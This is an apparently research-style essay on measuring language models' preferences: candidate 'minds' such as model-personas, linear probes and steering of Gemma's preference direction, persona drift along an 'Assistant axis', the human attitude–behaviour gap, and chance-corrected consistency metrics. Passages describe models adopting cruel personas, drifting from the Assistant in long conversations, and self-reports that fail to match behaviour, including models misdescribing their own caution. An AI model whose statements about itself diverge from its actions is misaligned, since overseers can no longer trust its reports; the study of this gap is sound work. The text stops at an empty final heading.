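In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which, if any, of the things involved in a chatbot's answers should count as a mind. They take four candidates from other philosophers and add two that depend on personas. Revealed preference theory applies only to a candidate that could have made all the choices in a study, and those choices usually come from separate conversations.

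| Candidate | What it is | Who chooses in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network defined by its weights, wherever it runs | The same chooser |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the network | Whichever machine is free |
| Virtual instance | The network as it runs in one conversation | A different chooser each time |
| Thread | A whole conversation, even if another model takes over partway | A different chooser each time |
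| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which a single persona is active | A different chooser each time |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms that produce a given persona in every conversation where it appears | The same chooser, if the persona is the same |

The physical instance is a poor candidate because providers split one conversation across several servers and run many conversations on the same chip, so the choices one machine makes may be unrelated. Beckmann and Butlin take the virtual instance more seriously because the network carries more than text from one word to the next. When someone asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its activity represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with that word. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would have to reread the text and might settle on a different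 ending.

In most preference studies, a virtual instance answers one question and then ends, so it never has the chance to contradict itself. The model makes every choice, but it may be playing personas that disagree. Only a model-persona could have made thousands of choices and also have one consistent set of values, so it is the best candidate for the single chooser. This requires that the same persona be recognisable from one conversation to the next, and Beckmann and Butlin say the evidence for such distinct personas is only partial. The evidence is strongest for the Assistant. If training removed every other persona, the model and the model-persona would in effect be the same thing.

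Even if each conversation is a separate chooser, a researcher can still pool their answers. Conversations that begin with the same weights and prompt are copies of each other, so asking a thousand of them one question each is like asking one person a thousand questions and wiping her memory after each. The resulting ranking describes what any copy would choose at the start of a conversation, but it may not describe a copy that is an hour into a task.

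### Reading and changing a preference inside the network

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Oscar Gilg and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind these choices. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and asked which task in each pair the model would complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to the Assistant's choices, then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities.

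A linear probe is a weighted sum. As a model reads a task, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, with 5,376 numbers for each token at each layer of Gemma. The probe multiplies each number x by a fixed weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced the utilities of 4,000 tasks, then tested the weights on new tasks. The predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of the training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe the researchers trained on a separate model that only encodes the meaning of text did worse.

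A probe could do well by detecting only what a task is about, so Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a reply that carried out each request, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. When Gemma played the Assistant, the harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones. When it played Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty, they scored 1.15 higher. The probe on the text-encoding model scored the harmful exchanges lower for both personas. This is good evidence that Gemma's probe responds to how the active persona rates a task. However, the gap cleanly reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, it narrowed but did not reverse.

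Researchers can also steer the model by pushing its activations in the direction the weights define. Gilg and colleagues added a multiple of the weights to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. This could move the probability that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%, while pushing in a random direction had no effect.

The researchers then used the same direction, trained only on the Assistant, while Gemma played six other personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it is conscious. On average, steering moved the probability from about 5% to about 95%. It could make Kross choose harmless tasks even though his instructions said that constructive work disgusted him, so the direction does more than make the model follow its persona instructions more closely.

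Steering barely worked in Qwen, where its effect was about a fifteenth as large as in Gemma in a small trial with ten pairs of tasks. Steering along this direction can change Gemma's choices, but Gemma doesn't depend on it. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, so the network must also have other ways of making them.

### Why a shared mechanism is not a shared ranking

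One direction moves the choices of all Gemma's personas, yet they rank the tasks very differently, much as two thermostats of the same make can be set to different temperatures. No two of the seven personas had utilities that correlated above 0.51, and the correlation between the Assistant and Kross was −0.15.

Even the mechanism is only partly shared. The Assistant's probe predicted Kross's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, while the Assistant's own utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with his. The probe therefore measures more than what the Assistant likes, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. In every pairing of the seven personas, one persona's probe predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas"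 in an earlier abstract, but the later text claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the results better.

Most of this evidence comes from personas that the researchers described in a prompt. When they instead trained Qwen to be a sadist by adjusting its weights, the Assistant's probe and the sadist's probe each had almost no ability to predict the other persona's preferences. But a probe did transfer to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into a small Llama model, so it is unclear whether the failure in Qwen came from the size of the model, the method of training or the persona itself.

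A prompted persona may also be only a role that the Assistant is playing. Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence that the Assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. Some of Kross's behaviour looks like the Assistant playing a role. In one transcript, when someone asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma declined to answer as a sadist and recommended empathy. If the Assistant was still partly active, it is less surprising that a direction trained on the Assistant could change Kross's choices.

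Gilg and colleagues also tested whether one set of preferences lies beneath all the personas, as the shoggoth picture might suggest. They applied a probe trained on one persona to the activations of another and examined its errors. The errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on, whereas they should have leaned towards the Assistant's if those lay beneath every persona. When the researchers controlled for the persona being tested, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they controlled for both the tested and training personas, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's.

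This is evidence against a hidden Assistant in Gemma. But the test was not designed to detect an underlying agent whose preferences are unlike those of any of the seven personas. It could also miss an agent that cares about its own future but not about which task it does.

### What an assigned character changes

Personas with different rankings could still share some habits because the same model plays them. In *ANIMASK* (September 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to separate what a character contributes to a choice from what the model would do anyway. They stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through, had six models play the main characters, and let the plots continue. At each decision, they reran the moment without the character's personality and goals, leaving only its name, location and factual memories.

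A separate language model put each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line. It also judged which steps the persona called for, without seeing what the character had done. Zhang and colleagues think of a choice as the product of two influences:

P(action) ∝ persona's weight on the action × model's willingness to produce it.

Suppose a persona favours making a threat over waiting by 3 to 1, but the model is four times as willing to write a scene of waiting as one with a threat. The odds of a threat are then 3 × 1/4, or 3 to 4, so the persona makes one about 43% of the time. A researcher who saw only these choices would conclude that the persona slightly prefers to wait.

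In about three decisions out of four, the model already acted within the persona's range without being given the persona, so a character could seem faithful to its persona even when the persona had made little difference. Depending on the model, the persona moved the action to a different step that fitted the persona in only 7% to 18% of decisions. When the model's default fell outside the persona's range, the persona brought the action into that range 54% to 68% of the time in five models, but only 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash.

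Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more cautious than their characters. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time. But the overall difference is less one-sided, since the model without the persona was milder than the persona required in about one decision in six and more forceful in about one in ten.

Only seven of the 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. This difference is weaker evidence about the models playing the characters, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran the world around the characters in every continuation and may have slowed all the stories down.

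A ranking fitted to a character's choices would therefore partly describe the model's defaults. This doesn't show that the model has goals of its own, because the defaults may be the Assistant's habits carrying over into other roles. It is also consistent with the finding that no common ranking underlies Gemma's personas, because two characters can share a reluctance to use force and still differ on whether they would rather write a poem or prove a theorem.

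The researchers also interviewed the characters during the stories. Isolde Varne, whose persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, affirmed this in every interview. At one decision, forceful action would have fitted her persona, but she backed down, as the model did without the persona. Across characters, the match between interview answers and a persona's traits hardly predicted how often that persona changed a choice (correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.09).

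Zhang and colleagues conclude that representing a persona is distinct from acting on it. Isolde is a good example of this, but the correlations are less convincing because the researchers had already excluded characters who did badly in the interviews, which left little variation in the scores. A gentle character might also know exactly who she is and still rarely differ from a cautious default.

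### Which persona answers the interview

Isolde's interviewers knew which persona they were questioning, but a researcher who asks a chatbot about its values usually assumes that the Assistant is answering. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, gives a reason to check. The researchers recorded the activations of three models in their default persona and while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default persona to get a direction, the Assistant axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

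The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

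The user's latest message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models close to the Assistant. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings, or to describe what its existence feels like, moved the model away from the Assistant. So did messages that revealed the user was emotionally vulnerable.

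An interview about preferences can easily contain messages of this kind. A researcher asks a model what it wants, the model answers that it is only an AI, and the researcher presses it to stop hedging. She may later check its behavior with coding problems that keep it near the Assistant persona. One persona may then answer the interview questions while another solves the coding problems, as in the earlier example of two personas with different levels of honesty.

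Nobody has yet shown that drift along the axis produces such a gap. Lu and colleagues did not measure the models' preferences as they drifted, and distance from the Assistant does not determine what a persona prefers, since the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from it. A short question that permits only "A" or "B" may also cause less drift than an open interview, because it is closer to a bounded task than to a long conversation about consciousness. The three models were much smaller than the leading ones and answered without reasoning first, and current models may stay closer to the Assistant.

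A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin supports the earlier suggestion of asking about preferences partway through a task. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the Aura persona and edited the stored activations from the model's own earlier replies, pushing them towards the Assistant without changing the text. They then asked the edited and unedited models who they were, ten times each. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". The persona therefore carries over partly through stored activations, which would be missing if the model were interviewed in a new conversation. Even partway through a task, a probing question could still move the model away from the persona that had been doing the task.

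Lu and colleagues also developed a method that could test for this directly. They set a minimum position on the Assistant axis and raise the model's activations to that minimum whenever they fall below it. A researcher could interview a model with and without the minimum, then compare both sets of answers with its choices at work. If the answers given with the minimum predicted those choices better, drift would explain part of the gap. If they did no better, even though the model had clearly drifted without the minimum, the researcher would have to look for another cause, perhaps the form of the questions or the Assistant itself.

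## How far human statements predict human actions

Even a language model that plays one character throughout might not do what it says, because people often don't either. Since the 1930s, social psychologists have studied the difference between what people say they value or intend and what they do, which they call the attitude–behaviour gap. An attitude here is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a church or a vaccine. The results of this research offer a standard for judging a model's consistency.

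### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same places asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no. He published the results in 1934, and many readers concluded that attitudes have little to do with behaviour.

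LaPiere's comparison of letters with visits has several flaws. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a handbook review by Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, mentions Dillehay's objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. An owner might refuse by post guests whom a desk clerk would accept. Almost half of the establishments never replied. The letter also asked about a whole group, whereas the clerk saw two neatly dressed, smiling people who were travelling with a white American. However, LaPiere also wrote to places the couple had not visited, and they gave similar answers, so the visits themselves had not caused the refusals.

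Even without these flaws, the study could not show whether attitudes predict behaviour, because nearly every establishment served the couple and there were almost no differences in behaviour to predict. The letters predicted the couple's average treatment very poorly, but we cannot tell whether the most prejudiced owners were also the most likely to turn the couple away.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and that the gap he found was between people's true attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire. He may therefore not have meant to show that attitudes fail to predict behaviour. This view of attitudes is close to the dispositional account of preference, on which a model's statements are only one kind of evidence about what it is disposed to choose.

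A later study by Howerton and colleagues found a similar contrast between responses to emails and to telephone calls. Bed and breakfasts more often refused or ignored an email about a honeymoon when it seemed to come from a man with a male partner than when it came from a heterosexual man. In a separate sample, every bed and breakfast accepted the booking by telephone, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. Both the emails and the calls asked for a room, so a gap like LaPiere's can appear between two actions, even when no one states an attitude.

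### From Wicker's review to the matching principle

Other researchers measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. In 1937, Corey gave students a questionnaire about cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Armitage and Christian give the correlation between the students' attitudes and their cheating as 0.02. By the late 1960s there were at least 45 studies of this kind. Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence in 1969 and found that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often "near zero". He doubted that people have stable attitudes that influence both what they say and what they do.

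These correlations are easier to interpret as rates of agreement. Suppose half of a group says it supports a cause and half of the group gives money to it. If the two were unrelated, words and actions would match for 50% of people. A correlation of 0.30 would raise this to 65%, and one of 0.50 would raise it to 75%, which still leaves a quarter of people whose words and actions don't match. This conversion works only when both splits are 50/50.

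Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that many of the studies had compared attitudes with acts that did not correspond to them. Every act has four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. For example, someone might enroll (action) on an evening course (target) at the local college (context) next term (time). A question about whether education is valuable specifies only the target, and even that loosely. Ajzen and Fishbein predicted that attitudes and acts would agree closely only when the measures of both specified the same elements, and found that strong relations required a match on at least the action and the target.

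People's attitudes predict an act better when they are about that specific act. The best evidence comes from studies that varied this match and kept everything else the same. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. Ajzen and colleagues report that, in the eight of those studies that allowed a direct comparison, general attitudes had a correlation of only 0.13 with a single act, while attitudes to the act itself had a correlation of 0.54. If half the people hold the attitude and half perform the act, attitude and action would match for 57% of people in the first case and 77% in the second.

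A researcher who wants to keep the general question can instead add up many acts. Someone who supports her church may miss a service because a child is ill, and another supporter may give time instead of money. Any single act therefore reflects a good deal besides the attitude, but these other influences partly cancel out in a total. If the attitude has a correlation of r with each act, any two acts have a correlation of c with each other, and all the acts vary equally, then

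correlation with the total of n acts = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c).

If an attitude has a correlation of 0.20 with each of a set of acts, and the acts have a correlation of 0.08 with one another, the attitude seems nearly useless for predicting any single act. But its correlation with the total is 0.48 for ten acts and 0.67 for a hundred. Fishbein and Ajzen found a similar pattern in 1974, when they asked people about their attitudes to religion and about a hundred religious acts. General attitudes usually predicted single acts badly, but correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total.

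The people in that study reported their own behaviour, which may have raised the correlation. Kraus found higher correlations in studies that relied on such reports, and someone who wants to appear devout can exaggerate both her faith and her attendance. Adding up acts also helps predict only a pattern of behaviour. Even if a person's values correlated strongly with a hundred small decisions, an employer could not tell from that whether she will falsify one particular report.

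Even after the recovery that followed Wicker, researchers therefore still needed to observe behaviour. *Attitudes and behavior*, another review of this literature, concludes that most studies found relations large enough to show that attitudes matter, but too small for attitudes to replace measures of behaviour.

### Lasting attitudes and intentions

Some attitudes predict behaviour much better than others. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, combined data from 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants, all of whom had formed attitudes to something unfamiliar, so that they could study how attitudes begin without years of earlier experience affecting the result. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people could recall them easily and when they stayed the same over time. Direct experience and repeatedly stating an attitude made it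 easier to recall. Attitudes were more stable when people were confident in them, or had information that was one-sided or relevant to the later behaviour.

People's attitudes also predict their actions better when they have something at stake. Sivacek and Crano asked students about a proposed exam that would be required for graduation, then gave them chances to oppose it by signing a petition or volunteering to help. Attitudes correlated with the separate acts at 0.60 to 0.74 among the third of students the exam would affect most, but only at 0.24 to 0.42 among the third it would affect least. If nothing is at stake for a language model, the least affected students may be the better comparison.

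An intention matches an act more closely than an attitude does, since "I will vote on Thursday" names the act itself. A 2002 review by Sheeran pooled ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour (described in Sheeran and Webb, 2016, *Intention Behaviour Gap*). Intentions therefore accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour (McDermott, 2016).

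When people's intentions and actions don't match, it is usually because they intended to act and didn't. People who don't intend to exercise, use condoms or attend a cancer screening rarely do so, but Sheeran found that between 26% and 57% of those who do intend to fail to follow through. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, a meta-analysis of exercise at the levels that public health guidelines recommend, reports a gap of 48% and attributes it to people who intended to exercise and didn't. A single figure for agreement between intention and action would hide this pattern, because it would count people who neither intended to act nor acted as consistent.

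A correlation may also overstate the influence of intentions. Someone who has run every morning for years will both intend to run tomorrow and do so, even if the intention adds nothing to the habit. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore collected 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions and checked whether behaviour changed as well. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour by 0.36. Strengthening people's intentions does change what they do, but by less than it changes the intentions.

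### What people say they would pay

Economists study a similar gap between what people say they would pay for something, such as protecting a forest, and what they pay when the offer is real. They call it hypothetical bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined the results of experiments measuring this gap and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average.

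This measures something different from a correlation. If everyone who said $30 paid $10, and everyone who said $60 paid $20, the correlation would be a perfect 1 although nobody paid what they said. The answers would be useless for setting a price but would rank people correctly by how much they care. The replies to LaPiere's letters did not predict the level of behaviour, and his study could not test whether they ranked respondents correctly.

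It is tempting to treat the real payment as the true preference and the answer as an exaggeration. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, explain why this isn't always right. Economists often estimate how much people value their lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If a job adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more, a worker who accepts it seems to value her life at $10 million:

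$1,000 / 0.0001 = $10,000,000.

But if she thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000, the same choice implies only $1 million, and people are bad at judging small risks. The people who take such jobs may also worry less about danger than most people do, and the jobs may differ in other ways that affect pay. A driver who doesn't wear his seat belt can sincerely believe that life is priceless. He may not be paying attention, and then his statement is a better guide to what he values than his behaviour.

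The seat belt example casts doubt on the assumption that a model's choices correct its statements. When the two conflict, the choice better predicts what the model will do in similar conditions. Whether it also better indicates what the model prefers depends on what caused the conflict.

### Which human causes could affect a language model

An early explanation for the gap was social desirability bias, the idea that people may misreport their attitudes to make a good impression. It has explained less of the gap than psychologists hoped. In the few early studies that compared direct questions with disguised ones, the direct questions predicted behaviour better. Modern tests that infer attitudes from reaction times have not clearly solved the problem either. Ajzen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on race and ethnicity in which these tests had a correlation of 0.14 with behaviour,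 compared with 0.19 for direct questions.

A language model could give socially desirable answers without caring about its reputation, because it learns from people who give them and from raters who reward answers they approve of. It could also copy people's exaggerations about hypothetical choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. They estimate that the model, when prompted to answer as a person, identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. The people's choices were also hypothetical, so this doesn't show that the model can predict how they would live, only how they would answer.

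Weak self-control is harder to imagine in a model than in a person. People often fill in questionnaires when they are calm and sober, then act when they are angry, frightened or drunk. New soldiers may sincerely expect to be brave under fire, and a questionnaire can't recreate combat to test that. A model has no appetite to resist. An impatient user or a looming deadline might still change what it does, but these reach it as text, and a researcher can put the same text before the question about values.

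Forgetting applies to language models only in an altered form. People who fail to act on an intention often say that they forgot. Across 94 samples, planning when, where and how to act improved the achievement of goals by 0.65 standard deviations. Better memory may not be the only reason plans help, because in one experiment a simple promise to return a survey worked just as well as a plan.

A model that states an intention in one conversation usually has no access to it in the next, so it cannot forget the intention as a person might. A person's intention can also help bring about the act, but when a model is tested in separate conversations, its statement cannot influence its choice. Any agreement between the two must come from something that shapes both, such as the weights or a persona. Within a long task, an early statement could lose its influence as text accumulates, or drop out of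 the model's input altogether, which would be closer to human forgetting.

People also change their minds. In one analysis of research on condom use, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 after a month but only 0.12 after a year. A model with fixed weights does not change in this way, though it can seem to if the company releases a new version under the same name and the researcher ends up testing two different models.

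Habit could have a close equivalent in language models. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, found that intentions guide behaviour when people have not learned an act well or perform it in unstable or difficult conditions. Otherwise, familiar surroundings can trigger the act with little thought. Post-training may create similar habits by rewarding the same kind of response to the same kind of request many thousands of times. A model might say that it values brevity and still write a long answer whenever someone asks for advice. If habit is the cause, the model's statements should predict its behaviour better on unfamiliar tasks than on routine ones. We would expect the opposite if unfamiliar tasks brought out a different persona.

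*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace et al., 2005) combined 797 studies and found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when an act is difficult or when people feel social pressure to perform it. For example, someone may want to give blood but be ineligible. Obstacles almost certainly affect language models in the same way. A model that says it values accuracy may get a calculation wrong, and one that says it would report a crime may have no tool for doing so. Instructions from a developer or user can act like social pressure. None of these failures would show that the model had misreported its values.

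The last cause, which also underlies constructed preferences, is that people may form an attitude only when they need one. Glasman and Albarracín describe research in which people rebuild their attitudes from the information they have at the time, so what they say matches what they do only if that information stays much the same. This cause applies easily to language models, because a researcher's question and a later task give a model different text to work from.

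### Inferring attitudes from behaviour

All of these explanations are reasons why behaviour doesn't follow from an attitude. The psychologist Daryl Bem reversed the order in his self-perception theory, developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. He proposed that people often work out their attitudes by observing what they do, much as an outsider would, and that they rely on this most when they have no clear feeling about something. Someone who has never thought about whether she likes jazz may notice that she keeps putting it on, and conclude that she does.

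On this theory, people's statements can match their actions without predicting them. If a researcher asks people about the environment after they have spent a morning sorting their recycling, some will call themselves environmentalists because of the recycling. Attitudes do tend to correlate more strongly with behaviour measured at the same time, or recalled from the past, than with behaviour measured later. Self-perception is one possible reason, but people also have more time to change their minds before a later measurement.

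A language model can work out what to say it prefers by reading its earlier choices when they are still in its context. If it has just chosen a translation task and someone asks what it enjoys, it can easily answer "translation" from the text alone, whether or not anything inside the model favours translation. This is another reason to ask about its values in a separate conversation.

### Whether there is a gap at all

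In 1963, Donald Campbell suggested that much of the inconsistency between words and deeds is only apparent. Refusing a Chinese couple by letter is easy, but refusing them in person means facing two polite guests. A very prejudiced owner would refuse them both ways, and an unprejudiced one would refuse them neither way. A moderately prejudiced owner would refuse them only by letter, which is the pattern LaPiere found. An owner would be truly inconsistent if he accepted the couple by letter and then turned them away at the door.

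Florian Kaiser and his colleagues have turned this idea into a method, often called the Campbell paradigm. They treat answering a question as one more act, and give every act a difficulty and every person an attitude. The probability that a person performs an act is

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(attitude − difficulty)).

Kaiser's model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but compares a person's attitude with the difficulty of an act instead of comparing two options. Suppose that saying "I care about the environment" has a difficulty of −2 and cycling to work all winter has a difficulty of 2. Someone with an attitude of 1 has a 95% chance of saying it but only a 27% chance of cycling. An ordinary survey would show a gap of 68 percentage points between statement and action. In Kaiser's view, this gap needs no further explanation, because the same attitude accounts for both figures. He and his colleagues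 have applied the method to 50 environmental behaviours, and Ajzen and colleagues call the results encouraging.

The method is testable because each act must have the same difficulty for everyone. Otherwise, researchers could explain away any gap between what people say and do by calling an act difficult whenever people failed to do it. If many people cycled all winter but would not say that they cared about the environment, a single attitude could not explain their behaviour. Even when the formula fits, it doesn't show what the "attitude" is. Ajzen and colleagues point out that it might be a value, an intention or just a tendency to behave in certain ways.

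There is also direct evidence against Campbell's explanation. In 2004, Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal asked people to contribute to a scholarship fund, sometimes hypothetically and sometimes with real money. People who agreed only when the question was hypothetical had attitudes to contributing just as favourable as those of people who agreed both times, whereas Campbell would expect their attitudes to be weaker. Sheeran found much the same for exercise, so difficulty cannot explain every case in which people don't do what they said they would.

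Applying the Campbell paradigm to language models would require a way to measure how difficult each act is for a model. Cycling through the winter is hard for nearly everyone for shared reasons, such as cold and effort, but refusing may take a model as few words as writing "I would refuse." Researchers could estimate difficulty from how often a wide range of models performs each act, then test whether the acts rank in the same order for every model. If some models readily did what others did least often, researchers could not attribute a mismatch between any one model's statements and actions to the difficulty of the act.

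## What a measured consistency rate shows about a language model

Several teams have measured how closely a language model's statements match its choices, but they measured different things, and their results vary widely. In one study, GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices agreed about 85% of the time. Another study found an average correlation of only 0.09 across 25 models. In a third, one model's correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when it could answer "it depends". Some of these consistency rates also change a lot after a simple correction.

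### Principles and scenarios

A researcher can ask a model about a general principle, then describe a situation and see whether the model follows the principle there. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several scenarios for each. They compared how often a model favoured a principle across ten rewordings of the question with how often it did so in the scenarios. A model that favoured a principle 90% of the time in general and 50% of the time in the scenarios would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, despite instructions to choose.

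These averages probably overstate the inconsistency, because a deviation can't be negative, so chance can only push it up from zero. A model that chose every answer by coin toss would have exactly the same tendency in both parts, but with ten rewordings and five scenarios, its average deviation would still be about 0.22.

Some of the deviations also don't look like contradictions. GPT-4.1 answered that people put physical attractiveness ahead of money when choosing a partner. When told it was Peter, it chose a very attractive woman over a richer one, but when told it was Kate, it chose a richer man over a very attractive one. The researchers counted the choice made as Kate as a deviation. A claim about what people generally want is consistent with Kate choosing differently, though the researchers may be right that the change reflects a gender stereotype. On the simulator view, Peter and Kate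 are also different characters. Nottingham, who later studied the same gap, defends forced choices in general but objects to prompts that give the model a human identity.

Gu and colleagues call the model's scenario choices revealed preferences, but the choices are hypothetical, as in most research on the gap between stated and revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues would call these choices stated preferences too, because the model never has to carry them out. Such studies are useful for judging a model that gives advice, because its answer is what affects the user, but they are weaker evidence about a model that acts on its own.

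In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) used a similar design on a much larger scale. They tested seven models on 56 values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. They asked each model whether it agreed with a value, then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. One model disagreed with the value of "social power" at work in India, but chose an action in which the speaker makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. The researchers counted this as a mismatch, though a manager who doesn't value power might do the same.

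The models' statements and choices conflicted in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap as substantial, because they measured agreement with an F1 score, which averaged 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo:

F1 = 2 × cases of double disagreement / (2 × cases of double disagreement + mismatches).

A double disagreement is a case in which the model rejected the value and also picked the action that went against it. The score excludes the large majority of cases, in which the model accepted the value both times. Counting those cases instead of the double disagreements would have given GPT-4o-mini a score of about 0.91 on the same data.

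### Correcting for chance

A measure that uses all the cases has to allow for agreement by luck. Suppose a researcher puts 100 situations to a model, which endorses honesty in 80 of them and acts honestly in 70. If its statements had nothing to do with its actions, we would still expect the two to agree in

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of the situations. If they agree in 74%, the model has done only 12 points better than chance, out of a possible 38. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a fraction:

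κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32.

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In this example, the model acts honestly in 62 of the 80 situations where it endorses honesty (78%) and in 8 of the other 20 (40%). Its statements help predict its actions, but less than a reader would expect from "74% consistent".

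If a model endorses honesty in 80 of 100 cases and acts on it in 70, at least ten cases must be mismatches, so kappa cannot exceed 0.74. A low kappa can therefore partly reflect a difference between how often the model endorses honesty and how often it acts on it, like the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay.

Correcting for chance agreement separates two models with similar raw figures in Shen and colleagues' data. GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices matched 85% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo's matched 81%. If each model's average F1 score held for all 7,392 cases together, chance alone would produce matches 71% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 78% for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the kappas would be about 0.47 and 0.14. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the action expressing the value about 97% of the time. Its statements and choices matched often mostly because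 it also said it agreed with most of the values.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Chance can make a rate of agreement look too high, while noise makes a correlation look too low. The reliability of a measure is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of statements × reliability of choices).

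Suppose the true correlation between a model's statements and choices is 0.9, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. A researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.58. If she knows the reliabilities, she can divide the observed correlation by √(0.6 × 0.7) to recover the 0.9.

This correction matters for one result in Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, but makes little difference to another. Contreras asked 25 models how well statements about typical chatbot habits, such as adding disclaimers, described them, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies on the five traits the statements covered. The models' self-descriptions were very reliable, but their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09.

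The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect self-description could have correlated with them at no more than about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that maximum, though with only 25 models it could still be due to chance. Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, had the most reliable ratings of the five traits. Its correlation was −0.14, and correcting for unreliable ratings moves it only to −0.18, so noise in the ratings does little to explain why models described their own caution so badly.

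Reliability also depends on what the researcher varies between repeats. A model's answers at a temperature of zero can look perfectly reliable even if a small rewording would change them. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had small models answer everyday dilemmas with a short decision and with lists of 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference. The value rankings they inferred from the short and long answers correlated only weakly, and changing the number of arguments also changed the rankings.

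Contreras found an even larger effect of format. He tried to measure the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenario questions, and the two methods produced unrelated rankings of the models (the average correlation was −0.07). The models' behaviour therefore could not closely match both measures. If it correlated equally with each, neither correlation could be above about 0.68.

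### Letting a model decline to choose

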